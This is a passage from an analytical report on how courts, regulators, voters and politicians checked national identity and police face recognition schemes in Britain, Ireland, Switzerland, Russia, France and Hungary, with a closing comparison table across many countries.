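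British employers must already check that each new employee may work in the country. Citizens can now show a passport or a birth certificate, but under the plan only the new ID would have counted. People who refused to enrol would have faced prosecution under Jamaica's 2017 Act, whereas British people who refused would have been unable to take a job, which is not very different for most working-age adults.

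Ministers said the scheme would stop people from using forged documents and show the Home Office which businesses were carrying out checks. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, an analysis for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop and Rutter object that nobody explained why employers in the shadow economy would check a digital ID more diligently than they check papers now. This is a serious weakness on suitability, because a digital ID helps an honest employer who might be fooled by a forged passport but does nothing about one who pays in cash and asks no questions. The government's best answer was that the records of who had run checks might have helped inspectors find such employers.

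A petition against the plan drew 2.98 million signatures, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026). An MP said in the debate reproduced by Westminster Brief that it was the fourth most signed in the history of Parliament's petition site. Every other major party criticised the plan (Trendall, *Identity crisis?*, 2026). Petitions do not bind ministers, and Labour had enough seats to outvote all its opponents, so the doubts of its own MPs probably mattered more. Many of them warned that the public would strongly oppose a compulsory scheme, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026).

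In January 2026 British ministers dropped the plan to make the digital ID compulsory and said they would accept other digital proof of the right to work, including biometric passports. They still planned to make the checks themselves digital, as Full Fact's *Digital ID* explains. A worker who has only a birth certificate could therefore still have to get digital proof, though not necessarily from the government.

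The purpose changed as well. On 10 March the minister in charge, Darren Jones, presented digital ID to the Commons as a way to reach public services on a phone or computer, and spoke of free childcare hours, driving licences and state pensions (Hansard, *Digital ID*, 2026). He had little choice, since the public had rejected the first version, and a voluntary ID that saves people paperwork is easier to defend. But changing the aim within six months makes it hard to judge whether the scheme is necessary, because catching illegal workers and simplifying childcare claims require different data and involve different users.

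The government announced a Digital Access to Services Bill in May. A week or so later, the Home Affairs Committee criticised ministers for rushing the policy's development and questioned whether they could deliver it.

Parliament never voted on the scheme itself. Labour replaced Starmer as leader with Andy Burnham, and on 18 July, two days before Burnham took office, a spokesperson said the scheme would be dropped (Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026)). As a junior minister in the 2000s, Burnham had been responsible for introducing Blair's identity cards. Dunlop and Rutter quote him warning, days after Starmer announced the scheme, that such a project can take up a huge amount of time and then come to nothing.

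### What the cancellation left in place

Officials were unsure what Burnham had cancelled. PoliticsHome reported that the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office apologised to staff who had worked on digital ID because nobody had told them before the announcement. The prime minister's spokesperson, when asked which part was ending, named the consultation and the departments' preparations.

The government had spent about £15 million on digital ID, and technical work had not started, so there were no users and no database to destroy. The official budget forecaster had estimated the cost at £1.8 billion over three years. Burnham said the money saved would help pay for a tax cut on household energy, but the spending plans had never included any money for digital ID. Departments would have had to fund it from their existing budgets, and they still have to find the cuts that will pay for lower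 energy bills.

Cancellation was therefore easy, as it had been in 2010, and for the same reason. It also took a good deal of luck. Burnham already disliked the idea, and he was taking over from an unpopular prime minister and looking for policies to drop. If Starmer had stayed, a voluntary version might well have become law.

Three related projects continue. GOV.UK One Login gives people a single account for government websites, and more than 13 million had used it by January 2026, according to the National Audit Office. GOV.UK Wallet stores official documents on a phone. The government also expects to issue a digital driving licence soon, though Full Fact says it is unclear whether employers will be able to accept it. Employers must still carry out right-to-work checks, which they can already do digitally, according to a statement from the incoming prime minister's team reported in Hürriyet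 Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

Private companies do much of this work. The National Audit Office counts 275 firms in the market, whose services include checks for employers and landlords. In its description, a person typically sets up a digital ID by scanning her passport, including its chip, and filming her face with her phone. The service then checks that the video is live and that her face matches the passport. Burt (2026), in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, reports that certified private verification is close to becoming mandatory. Someone looking for work in a few years may therefore still have to submit to a face check, run by a company under government standards. This one-to-one check needs no central database, so it is less dangerous than the register of 2006. But the word "scrapped" overstates the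 victory of people who signed the petition because they did not want to prove their identity by phone.

Britain's old computer systems may protect privacy as much as the cancellation does. Patients, taxpayers, drivers and pupils all have different numbers, and the same man may appear as J. Smith in one department and John H. Smith in another. Even after an official has verified his identity, someone must still find his record in each system. The National Audit Office rightly treats this separation as an obstacle to good services, but it also makes it harder to do what American agencies did with Social Security numbers in 2025. The auditors describe how Austria gets some of the benefit without the danger by issuing a different token for each sector, so that an office can recognise a person without being able to link her records to those in another sector. Britain's separation is mostly an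 accident, and a government could remove it through ordinary modernisation without calling the result an identity scheme.

The two British cancellations also differ in law. The coalition repealed a statute and destroyed the data, whereas Burnham changed a policy, and a successor can change it back. That successor would need Parliament's approval for anything compulsory, but could build on a wallet and a login that millions of people already use.

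### Ireland: who may demand the card

The Irish regulator had to deal with a scheme that most of the country had already joined. Ireland's Department of Social Protection issues the Public Services Card to people who complete SAFE 2 registration. Software turns each applicant's photograph into a face template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and searches the templates on file for duplicates, as the compliance firm VinciWorks explains in *Is your use of facial recognition breaking the law?* Anyone who refuses to register cannot get welfare payments. In 2021 the department held templates for 70 percent of the population, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025).

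The Commission enforces data protection law in Ireland. In August 2019, after a first inquiry that did not deal with facial data, it concluded that the department could require the card for its own welfare payments, but that other public bodies had no legal basis for insisting on it when someone applied for a passport, for example. It also objected to the department keeping applicants' supporting documents indefinitely, and found that the department had told people too little about how it used their data.

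The government rejected the findings and kept issuing cards. The Commission then served an enforcement notice, a formal order to comply, and the department appealed to the Circuit Court but later dropped the appeal. In December 2021 the two sides published an agreement that let other public bodies keep accepting the card as long as they offered at least one other way to prove identity. This gave Irish people roughly what Bryan Sykes had thought Jamaicans should have, though no court decided whether to uphold the 2019 findings.

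### The decision on face matching

The Commission had left the biometric data for a separate inquiry, which it opened on its own initiative in July 2021. It did not need a claimant with standing, a requirement that often delays cases in Mexico and the United States, but it still took almost four years to decide.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into the card | October 2017 to August 2019 | Nearly 2 years |
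| Dispute over the findings | August 2019 to December 2021 | 2 years and 4 months |
| Inquiry into face matching | July 2021 to June 2025 | 3 years and 11 months |
| Time allowed to find a legal basis | June 2025 to March 2026 | 9 months |

On 12 June 2025 the Commission announced that the department had failed to identify a valid legal basis for collecting the face data, and that keeping the data was therefore unlawful too. It accepted that the state might have good reasons for the checks, but said that processing on this scale still required a law with concrete safeguards, precise enough for people to foresee how the state would use their face data.

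The Commission also found that the Irish department's data protection impact assessment lacked details in the parts that should have examined necessity, proportionality and the risks to people. In Kenya, the judges had asked mainly whether an assessment existed.

The sanctions were a reprimand, a fine of €550,000 and a conditional order. The fine was about 16 cents for each person whose template the department held. Irish law caps fines on public bodies at €1 million, and such fines only move money from one part of the state to another. The order had more force because it required the department to find a valid legal basis within nine months or stop processing biometric data for SAFE 2. European law counts storage as processing, so the order seems to cover the existing templates. It does not clearly cover the ordinary photographs, from which software could quickly produce new templates.

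The government could satisfy the order by asking parliament for a clearer statute, which would cost little and would not require it to delete any data. The Commission said it had no objection in principle to SAFE 2 registration and had found no evidence of poor security. A new statute would still be an improvement, because elected members would have to debate how long the state may keep a face template and who may search it, which they had not done before the department collected millions of templates.

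The department instead contested the decision in July 2025, maintaining that the processing was legal, according to Biometric Update's *DSP challenges Irish data regulator’s fine, says processing face biometrics is legal*. An expert told the outlet that the dispute was likely to drag on. Delay in such a case helps the department, because people who need welfare payments have to register in the meantime.

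The regulator's strength is that it is hard to abolish. Mexico's Congress abolished its data protection authority a few months before it ordered a biometric register. An Irish government that tried the same thing would end up before the EU's Court of Justice, because EU law requires each member state to have an independent authority. The government could still understaff the Data Protection Commission or appoint timid commissioners. It could also legislate for face matching, but the law would have to meet European standards that the Irish parliament cannot change by itself.

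### What the Swiss redesigned

Swiss voters can stop a scheme before it begins. If opponents of a new federal law collect 50,000 signatures within a hundred days, the law goes to a national vote. In March 2021 about 64 percent rejected a law under which private companies would have issued an electronic identity, or e-ID, with the state confirming the holders' details. Opponents mainly argued that a bank or an insurer should not run something so close to a passport.

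When voters reject a proposal, they don't give reasons, so the government has to guess what they would accept. The Swiss government changed its e-ID plan so that the federal state issues the e-ID and the holder's data stay on her phone. The new e-ID is also free and optional (news summary, *Swiss Voters Narrowly Approve e‑ID Amid Legal Challenge*). The government tested open-source software and a state wallet called Swiyu before the second vote, and holders can choose which details to disclose (Biometric Update, *Switzerland Supreme Court says digital ID plan should go ahead*).

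The National Audit Office explains how such wallets generally work. An authority issues a credential, for example "over 18", and signs it electronically. The holder stores it on her phone. When she buys wine, the shop's software checks the signature to confirm that the credential is genuine and unaltered. The shop does not learn her date of birth or need to consult the authority's database. A check of this type need not leave a record with the state, whereas an Aadhaar check through the central system leaves one with UIDAI.

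The Swiss e-ID is more a digital document than a biometric scheme like India's, and the state already held the photographs on passports and identity cards. The redesign is still relevant to biometric schemes because it shows that a state can let people prove their identity online without keeping a central log of when they do so. The redesign cannot by itself stop people from enrolling twice. Switzerland can do without searching everyone's fingerprints for duplicates because nearly everyone there already has a reliable identity document, which was not true in India in 2009.

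### A majority of 21,270

On 28 September 2025 the new law passed with 50.39 percent, a majority of 21,270 votes. A month later, in the slides *Nach der Abstimmung, was jetzt?* (2025), the Federal Chancellery called the result worrying because voters had diverged so far from politicians. It asked whether such proposals were right in substance, as well as whether officials had explained them properly.

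Opponents asked the Federal Supreme Court to annul the Swiss e-ID vote. Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company, had given 30,000 francs to a business committee that campaigned for the law. The referendum committee argued that a state-controlled company must stay neutral, as Biometric Update's *Committee wants to cancel Swiss e-ID vote result* reported. Two media groups, Ringier and TX Group, had together given another committee support worth 163,000 francs.

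The court let the result stand on 21 April 2026. Its press release, *Beschwerden verspätet* (Bundesgericht, 2026), says the complaints about Swisscom came too late. The donation had appeared on an official campaign finance website on 26 August 2025. Voters have three days to complain after discovering a problem, and the judges held that interested voters could reasonably have looked at the site by 30 August. The complaints followed a newspaper report of 21 September. The court did examine the media companies' contributions. Private media have no general duty to be neutral, and the court found no irregularities serious enough to annul a vote.

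A short deadline makes sense when it allows officials to correct a problem before people vote. Here it is harsh on voters, who would have to read a register of donations in the week it comes out. Because of the deadline, the court also never decided whether Swisscom had broken the rules. Three of the five judges were in the majority, and two strongly criticised the company, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Supreme Court refuses to annul e-ID vote*. It would be difficult to show that 30,000 francs changed 10,600 votes, and just as difficult to rule it out when the result was so close.

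The government confirmed the official result on 30 April. It had already postponed the launch to December 2026 to settle technical and legal questions, and the industry body digitalswitzerland welcomed the ruling in *e-ID kann endgültig in die Umsetzung gehen* (2026) because the launch could now go ahead on that date. The 2021 vote had delayed the scheme by more than four years, and the state had to design a second system. It did not have to delete anything or withdraw any cards, because the first law never took effect.

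A later Swiss parliament could make the e-ID compulsory or hand it to private companies, but opponents could force a referendum on the amendment. Few politicians would be confident of winning it, since the last vote was decided by less than one percentage point. Changes that need no new statute are harder to stop, because the government settles many details of the e-ID in an ordinance. It consults the public on the ordinance, but opponents cannot force a referendum on it.

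## How courts have judged police face recognition

Neither of Britain's cancelled identity schemes affected the police, who hold photographs of people they have arrested and can look for those faces in a crowd. In April 2026 the High Court in London upheld the Metropolitan Police's rules for doing so. The European courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg have ruled against the authorities in two cases that began with protesters. The judges in these cases mostly asked whose face the police may look for, where, and why, and no court held that police may never use face recognition.

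### How software compares faces

Software first finds the face in a picture and adjusts it to a standard size and angle. A neural network then turns it into a template, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on millions of photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose. The similarity score for two faces measures how close their lists are.

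The Met's live face recognition cameras are generally mobile, and the software compares the face of everyone who walks past with a watchlist of people the police want to find, according to *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in London*, an explanation by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

### Why a tiny error rate can produce many wrong names

If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, the expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons divided by a million.

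| Use | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor against one person's record | 1 | 0.000001 |
| One passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 passers-by against the same watchlist | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| One photograph against 50 million identity photographs | 50 million | 50 |

A one-to-one check, such as the face authentication that Indian pensioners use with Aadhaar, will therefore almost never accept a stranger. But a detective who searches 50 million identity photographs for a man on a street camera can expect about 50 wrong candidates. The man should also be among the candidates if his photograph is in the database, but if he is a foreign visitor with no record, every candidate will be the wrong person.

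The calculation assumes that the software returns everyone above the threshold and that the one-in-a-million rate holds for these people and these pictures. The second assumption is weaker. The software is much more likely to confuse brothers, for example, than two people picked at random. NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others.

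A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more faces. In NIST's ongoing tests, the best one-to-one algorithms wrongly reject fewer than 1 percent of pairs of good photographs of the same person when set to allow one false match in a million. Street cameras miss more faces. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Met and South Wales Police's software on volunteers. At one common setting, it spotted 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, with 10,000 people on the list.

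That is one false match in 60 million comparisons, far better than the rate in the example. At that rate, a search of 50 million photographs would return about one wrong candidate. But a police force that searched for thousands of faces would still get thousands of wrong names, and even one could lead officers to pursue the wrong person if they trusted it.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face in Cardiff while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the system was designed to delete a person's facial template almost immediately if it found no match. The judges still treated the scans as an interference with his private life that the police had to justify under the European Convention on Human Rights.

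In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Ed Bridges on three of his five grounds against South Wales Police. First, the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law", the legality step of the proportionality test. The force's policies left individual officers to decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category covered people the police wanted intelligence about, which could mean almost anyone. Second, the data protection impact assessment was deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe privacy rights. Third, the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its duty to check.

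Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everyone whose face the cameras had scanned, possibly as many as 500,000 people over about 50 deployments. The judges replied that the effect on each person was as negligible as the effect on him, and that the number of people affected did not give a trivial harm more weight.

The British judges did not add up the intrusions on everyone scanned, which is hard to accept for a technology whose purpose is to scan everyone. Finding a wanted man benefits the whole public, so a court that adds up the benefits but not the intrusions will nearly always find for the police. Mexico's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in 2022, when it counted the 123 million phone lines that a biometric register would have covered. A fair defence of the British judges is that a scan deleted within a second is a much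 smaller intrusion than a permanent record.

The court declared the force's use of the system unlawful. It did not forbid police from using face recognition under better rules, and the police began writing them.

### The London ruling of April 2026

On 23 February 2024, a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Thompson, who is Black, volunteers with young people in areas affected by youth violence. Officers stopped him, asked him for proof of identity and threatened him with arrest when he would not give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* says they held him for more than 20 minutes and checked him for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group.

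Carlo and Thompson challenged the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after the stop. The High Court therefore judged the new rules, not how officers had treated Thompson. They accepted that the police had the power to use live face recognition, but argued that the policy still left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use it.

Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows face recognition only in places with a lot of crime or where missing people are likely to be, at events and sites that need protection, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will turn up. It says who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might frighten people away from a lawful protest. The judges held that these rules fixed the defects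 found in *Bridges*.

The claimants objected that officers could identify crime hotspots partly by "operational experience". The judges read this as the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data, and called it "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer. They also rejected the argument that the policy let the Met scan any crowded place, because the policy's criteria do not include the number of people passing.

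The decision is persuasive on the question the claimants raised, since the 2024 policy is plainly more detailed than the Welsh one. But the claimants did not ask whether the policy was proportionate, or whether the Met had complied with its equality duty, an argument that had helped Bridges win. The judges said the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. They also refused to admit an expert's reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because neither point affected whether the rules were clear enough. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

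One of them is who controls the rules. The Met wrote its own policy and can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. Opponents could challenge a later version if it was too vague, but a clear rule permitting much wider use would survive the argument that failed here, and they would have to show that the use was disproportionate. As with Kenya's missing impact assessments, the authority that lost in court could fix the defect by writing a better document.

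Big Brother Watch is campaigning for an appeal. Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, has promised record investment to make live face recognition available to police across England and Wales. It also reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, welcomed the ruling and the minister's statement.

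### The police case for the cameras

Police argue that the cameras find wanted people officers would otherwise miss. The Met's annual report on live face recognition lists 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, from about 3.15 million faces scanned. In January 2025, a camera in south London picked out a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the High Court's decision a "victory for public safety" (Police Professional, *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR*, 2026).

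The report records ten false alerts, or one for every 315,000 faces. That is a much lower rate than in the laboratory's test, probably because the Met sets a higher threshold, and it means that someone stopped after an alert was usually the right person. On this evidence, the cameras do not constantly misidentify innocent people. However, eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten alerts are too few to establish a rate, and the pattern depends partly on where the police put the cameras, but it is a good reason to keep checking the software for bias.

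The arrest figure also has limits. The police made about one arrest for every 3,300 faces, and they would have caught some of those people anyway. Nobody has published a trial that compares the cameras with the same number of officers doing ordinary work. A low error rate does not answer every objection either, because more accurate software is also better at identifying people at a demonstration.

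### A lone protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed protester. He travelled alone and disturbed nobody. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week after his journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for not giving notice of his demonstration.

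Glukhin said the police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through live cameras. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the software. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account, noting how quickly the police had identified him and that the government had offered no other explanation. This reasoning may prove as useful as the rest of the ruling, because people can rarely know that software has searched for them. If courts demanded direct proof, police would benefit from keeping no records.

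The judges applied the last part of the Convention's test, whether the measure was "necessary in a democratic society". They found no pressing need to use such an intrusive method against someone whose only offence was protesting peacefully without giving notice. They held unanimously that Russia had violated the protester's rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages, plus costs.

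Russia was always unlikely to pay. The Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Russia's parliament then passed a law against carrying out the court's judgments that became final after that month. The court could still hear the case because the events had taken place while Russia was bound by the Convention. But it has no police or bailiffs, so it relies on governments to comply and on other Council members to press those that do not.

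So the ruling did not switch off Moscow's cameras. It matters in practice because lawyers can cite it in the 46 remaining member states of the Council of Europe, against governments that still want to be seen to obey the court. But it supports only limited claims, because the judges said they were deciding how police had treated one protester, not whether face recognition is lawful in general. A court could follow *Glukhin* and still allow police to use face recognition to search for a murder suspect.

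### Clear reasons for taking a suspect's photograph

Many watchlist photographs come from police stations. In May 2020 French police detained a climate activist, known in court papers as HW, for organising a demonstration in Paris without notice and for disobedience. He identified himself but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*. A court acquitted him of the offence for which the police had wanted the data, but fined him €300 for refusing to provide it.

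The Paris appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether police could take biometrics from every suspect without giving reasons. On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that they could not (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data solely*, 2026). The EU directive on police data allows biometric processing only when it is strictly necessary, and reasonable suspicion of an offence is not enough by itself. National law must set out the specific purposes of the collection. An officer must decide whether collection is necessary in the particular case and give reasons, which can be brief. A state cannot lawfully penalise a suspect for refusing if the collection was unlawful.

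HW had given his name, so the police would have needed another purpose, such as comparing his fingerprints with those on a piece of evidence. The court left his case for the French judges to decide.

The ruling, known as *Comdribus*, limits the supply of face images that police can search later, though it did not directly concern face recognition. About 9 percent of the French population appear in biometric databases, according to figures reported by EU governments and cited in EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law*. In EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* (2026), the campaign group La Quadrature du Net calls for the French police databases to be dismantled. The ruling only sets a condition for each collection, and someone who wants old data erased would have to argue that the police took it unlawfully.

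Police practice may not change much. The Court of Justice had already told national authorities in two earlier cases that they must show strict necessity, yet French police kept collecting biometric data. Officers may also learn to satisfy the new duty with a standard sentence, which would be hard to challenge unless judges insist on details of the case. Police can also keep lawfully collected data for a long time. In November 2025 the same court accepted Czech rules that set no fixed time limit on storage, provided police follow the directive's other requirements, according to Biometric Update's *EU police can store biometrics with no time limit if processing rules*.

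*Comdribus* also concerned only people the police suspect. An identity scheme collects photographs from everyone, and the police can search them if the law allows it.

### Hungary opens its identity photographs

Hungary's parliament expanded police use of face recognition in stages. A 2015 law set up a national register of face templates and let police use it in criminal investigations. In 2024 parliament added petty offences that can lead to detention. On 18 March 2025 it added all other petty offences, including those punishable only by a fine. It passed this change within 24 hours and without public consultation, as part of a package meant to stop Pride marches.

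The templates come from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025). Nearly every adult in Hungary has at least one of these documents. The police could now use a driving licence photograph taken years earlier to identify someone at a march.

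The package banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality or gender change. Anyone who attended one could be fined up to €500. According to the reasons printed with the law in Magyar Közlöny, the official gazette, attending is an offence only if the police have told people on the spot that the assembly is banned. The tax authority could collect the fine after thirty days, even during an appeal. People who covered their faces to avoid identification risked up to a year in prison, because covering one's face is a crime at any Hungarian assembly.

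Police routinely film demonstrations. The *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), by the Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, describes how an officer can open a petty offence case, send in a still image and receive codes for the five closest matches in the register. The police then decide which of the five, if any, is the person in the picture. If the system returns the five nearest faces however poor the resemblance, a search for a tourist who is not in the register will produce five Hungarians who are not the person in the picture.

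Nobody outside the government knows how often this happens. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities which software they used and how accurate it was, but they refused to say. Police bodies said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications. In July 2025 the group complained to the data protection authority.

### Who challenged the Hungarian law

Four Hungarian rights groups organised assemblies, let the police ban them and took the bans to court. The supreme court, the Kúria, upheld the bans. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), the court accepted that any display of homosexuality was enough to make an assembly illegal, and in September 2025 it approved a ban on the Pécs march, even though the march also commemorated victims of the Holocaust. The groups then applied to the European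 Court of Human Rights.

European organisations objected to the face searches themselves. Simon and colleagues argued that the law broke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its AI Act, and cited *Glukhin*. More than 40 groups asked the European Commission to investigate. heise online's *Pride parades* reported that a Commission spokesperson criticised the law and said the Commission would not hesitate to act. But a year after the law passed, the use of face recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged", according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, one of the groups behind the campaign.

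One reason may be that the police fined nobody in the capital, so there was no fine to contest. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the June 2025 march a city event, and between 100,000 and 300,000 people came. Witnesses saw vans with face recognition cameras there and later in Pécs. The authorities then announced that they would not bring petty offence cases against the Budapest marchers. This made practical sense, since even 100,000 cases would have swamped the police. When the Civil Liberties Union asked how officers would cope with thousands of identified people, the police answered only that related cases could be merged.

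The turnout suggests that the threat of identification failed in Budapest, or even backfired. But turnout figures don't show who stayed at home, and the threat may still have deterred people with more to lose, such as a teacher in a small town whose employer did not know she was gay.

### What became of it in 2026

Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 and the organiser of the Pécs march in February. Viktor Orbán, whose government had passed the law, lost the election in April. Nine days after the vote, on the same day as the London ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2021 "child protection" law, the basis for the assembly ban, breached EU law. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) welcomed the judgment as a landmark. Prosecutors cited the EU judgment when they dropped the case against Karácsony, according to GCN's *Charges dropped against Budapest's Mayor for organising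 Pride* (2026).

Watermark Out News (2026) reported that on 29 May the police approved the 2026 Budapest Pride march and placed restrictions on three counter-demonstrations. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) noted in mid-June that the rules that could be used to harass marchers were still in force. People could march because the authorities had decided not to apply those rules.

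On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The clause now protects children from material that can "seriously impair" their development. The assembly ban relies on that clause, so it should no longer apply to a Pride march, although a hostile government could try to interpret the new wording broadly.

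The power to search identity photographs does not depend on that clause. The 2025 amendment covers every petty offence, including jaywalking, and it is unclear whether parliament has repealed it. In June the rights groups asked for an immediate return to the narrower 2024 rules, followed by a public debate about which offences are serious enough to justify a search. The 2024 rules would still keep the register and let police use it in criminal investigations. Organising a banned assembly and covering one's face at a lawful one are both crimes in Hungary, so police could still search for some protesters.

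## Which checks held and which gave way

The disputes over identity schemes ended very differently, and some have not ended.

| Scheme | Who acted, and on what ground | Enrolment by then | Decision | State's response | What remains in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Aadhaar (2018) | Supreme Court; proportionality | 1.2 billion people | Upheld for welfare, with limits on private use and logs | Let companies back in through a 2019 law and 2025 rules | Six-month limit on UIDAI's logs; no duty to link phones or bank accounts |
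| Kenya, Huduma Namba (2020–21) | High Court; privacy, then a missing impact assessment | Millions | No DNA or GPS data; no cards before an assessment | Next government replaced the scheme | Scheme gone, but no order to delete its data |
| Kenya, Maisha Namba (2023–24) | High Court; missing assessment, then risk of lasting harm | Rollout under way by the second halt | Two temporary halts | Carried out an assessment; both halts lifted | Cards in mass production; no final judgment |
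| Jamaica, NIDS (2019) | Supreme Court; privacy, liberty and equality | None | Whole Act void | Passed a voluntary Act in 2021 | No duty to enrol |
| Mauritius, identity card (2015) | Supreme Court; privacy | Under way since 2013 | No central fingerprint storage under the existing law | Said it had deleted the prints; kept photographs | Prints on cards only, by the government's account |
| France, identity file (2012) | Constitutional Council; privacy | None | File struck out | Created the TES file by decree in 2016 | Central file with no search from print to name |
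| EU, fingerprints on cards (2024) | Court of Justice; wrong treaty article | Under way across the EU | Regulation invalid but still in effect | Adopted a near copy in 2025 | Fingerprints compulsory; offices erase their copies within 90 days |
| Mexico, PANAUT phone register (2021–22) | Supreme Court; necessity | None | Suspended, then void | Began a new phone register | Register without biometrics |
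| Mexico, biometric CURP (since 2025) | Judges in individual suits; irreversible harm | Just starting | Suspensions for single claimants | Appealed and kept enrolling | A few exemptions; Supreme Court yet to rule |
| United States, SAVE (2026) | Federal judge; privacy and procedure statutes | None needed; agencies held the records | Overhaul set aside | Won a stay | System running during the appeal |
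| Britain, identity register (2010) | Parliament, after an election | Under 15,000 cards | Register destroyed | Complied | No register |
| Britain, digital ID (2026) | Incoming prime minister; policy | None | Plan dropped | None needed | Government login, wallet and digital work checks |
| Ireland, Public Services Card (2019–25) | Data protection regulator; no legal basis | Face templates of 70 percent of people | Offer alternatives to the card; justify face matching or stop | Agreed on alternatives; contested the face decision | Alternatives to the card; face matching in dispute |
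| Switzerland, e-ID (2021) | Voters | None | Privately issued e-ID rejected | Redesigned it under state control | Data on the holder's phone; launch due this month |

Most of these states later introduced another version of what they had lost in court, so a fair way to judge a check is by how much the second version differs from the first. By that measure, Jamaica's court achieved a good deal and the EU's very little.

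### Early rulings last better than late ones

Six of the schemes had few or no users when they were stopped: Jamaica's, France's, Switzerland's, Mexico's phone register and the two British ones. None of the six reached most of the population in its original form. Judges were more reluctant to interrupt schemes in daily use, as the EU fingerprint case and both Maisha Namba halts show.

Kenyan judges still take account of how far a project has gone. In July 2026 two petitioners asked the High Court to suspend electronic logbooks for vehicles, partly on data protection grounds. Justice Patricia Nyaundi Mande declined to treat the request as urgent and noted that the transport authority had already begun issuing the logbooks (Kipkemoi, 2026, *Bid to halt NTSA e-logbook rollout lands in court*). She postponed the matter by only six days, so this is limited evidence.

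Whether a court's check holds seems to depend more on how many people rely on a scheme than on how many have enrolled in it. Millions of Kenyans had enrolled in Huduma Namba when Justice Ngaah stopped the card, but they still had the old identity card. The Mauritian fingerprint database was already operating, but the country's identity cards worked without a central copy of the prints. The Maisha Namba halts, by contrast, stopped people from getting any card.

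Dependence on national identity systems is likely to grow. *Digital public infrastructure across Africa* (Klaaren, 2026) describes a rising international push to link them to payment systems. A judge who suspended an identity system linked this way might also stop people from paying for things.

Suing early is not enough either. Puttaswamy waited six years for a judgment. The Indian legal site The Leaflet wrote that the state and private bodies "blatantly disregarded" the interim orders during that time. In Mexico, each early suspension protected only one person.

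### Specific duties bind better than broad principles

Kenya best supports this view. Arguments based on the right to privacy had not stopped its identity card, but the lack of an impact assessment did. In the United States, detailed statutes also gave a judge grounds to set aside the SAVE overhaul.

These duties made court challenges easier to win, but the victories were easy to undo. An impact assessment was enough in Kenya, and another statute has been enough in the United States, at least for now. The EU's court ruled on the most specific ground, that the law was based on the wrong treaty article, and its ruling changed almost nothing.

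Judges in Jamaica and Mexico relied on broad rights and forced larger changes. They could do so because they applied the proportionality test more strictly than the majority on India's Supreme Court did to welfare.

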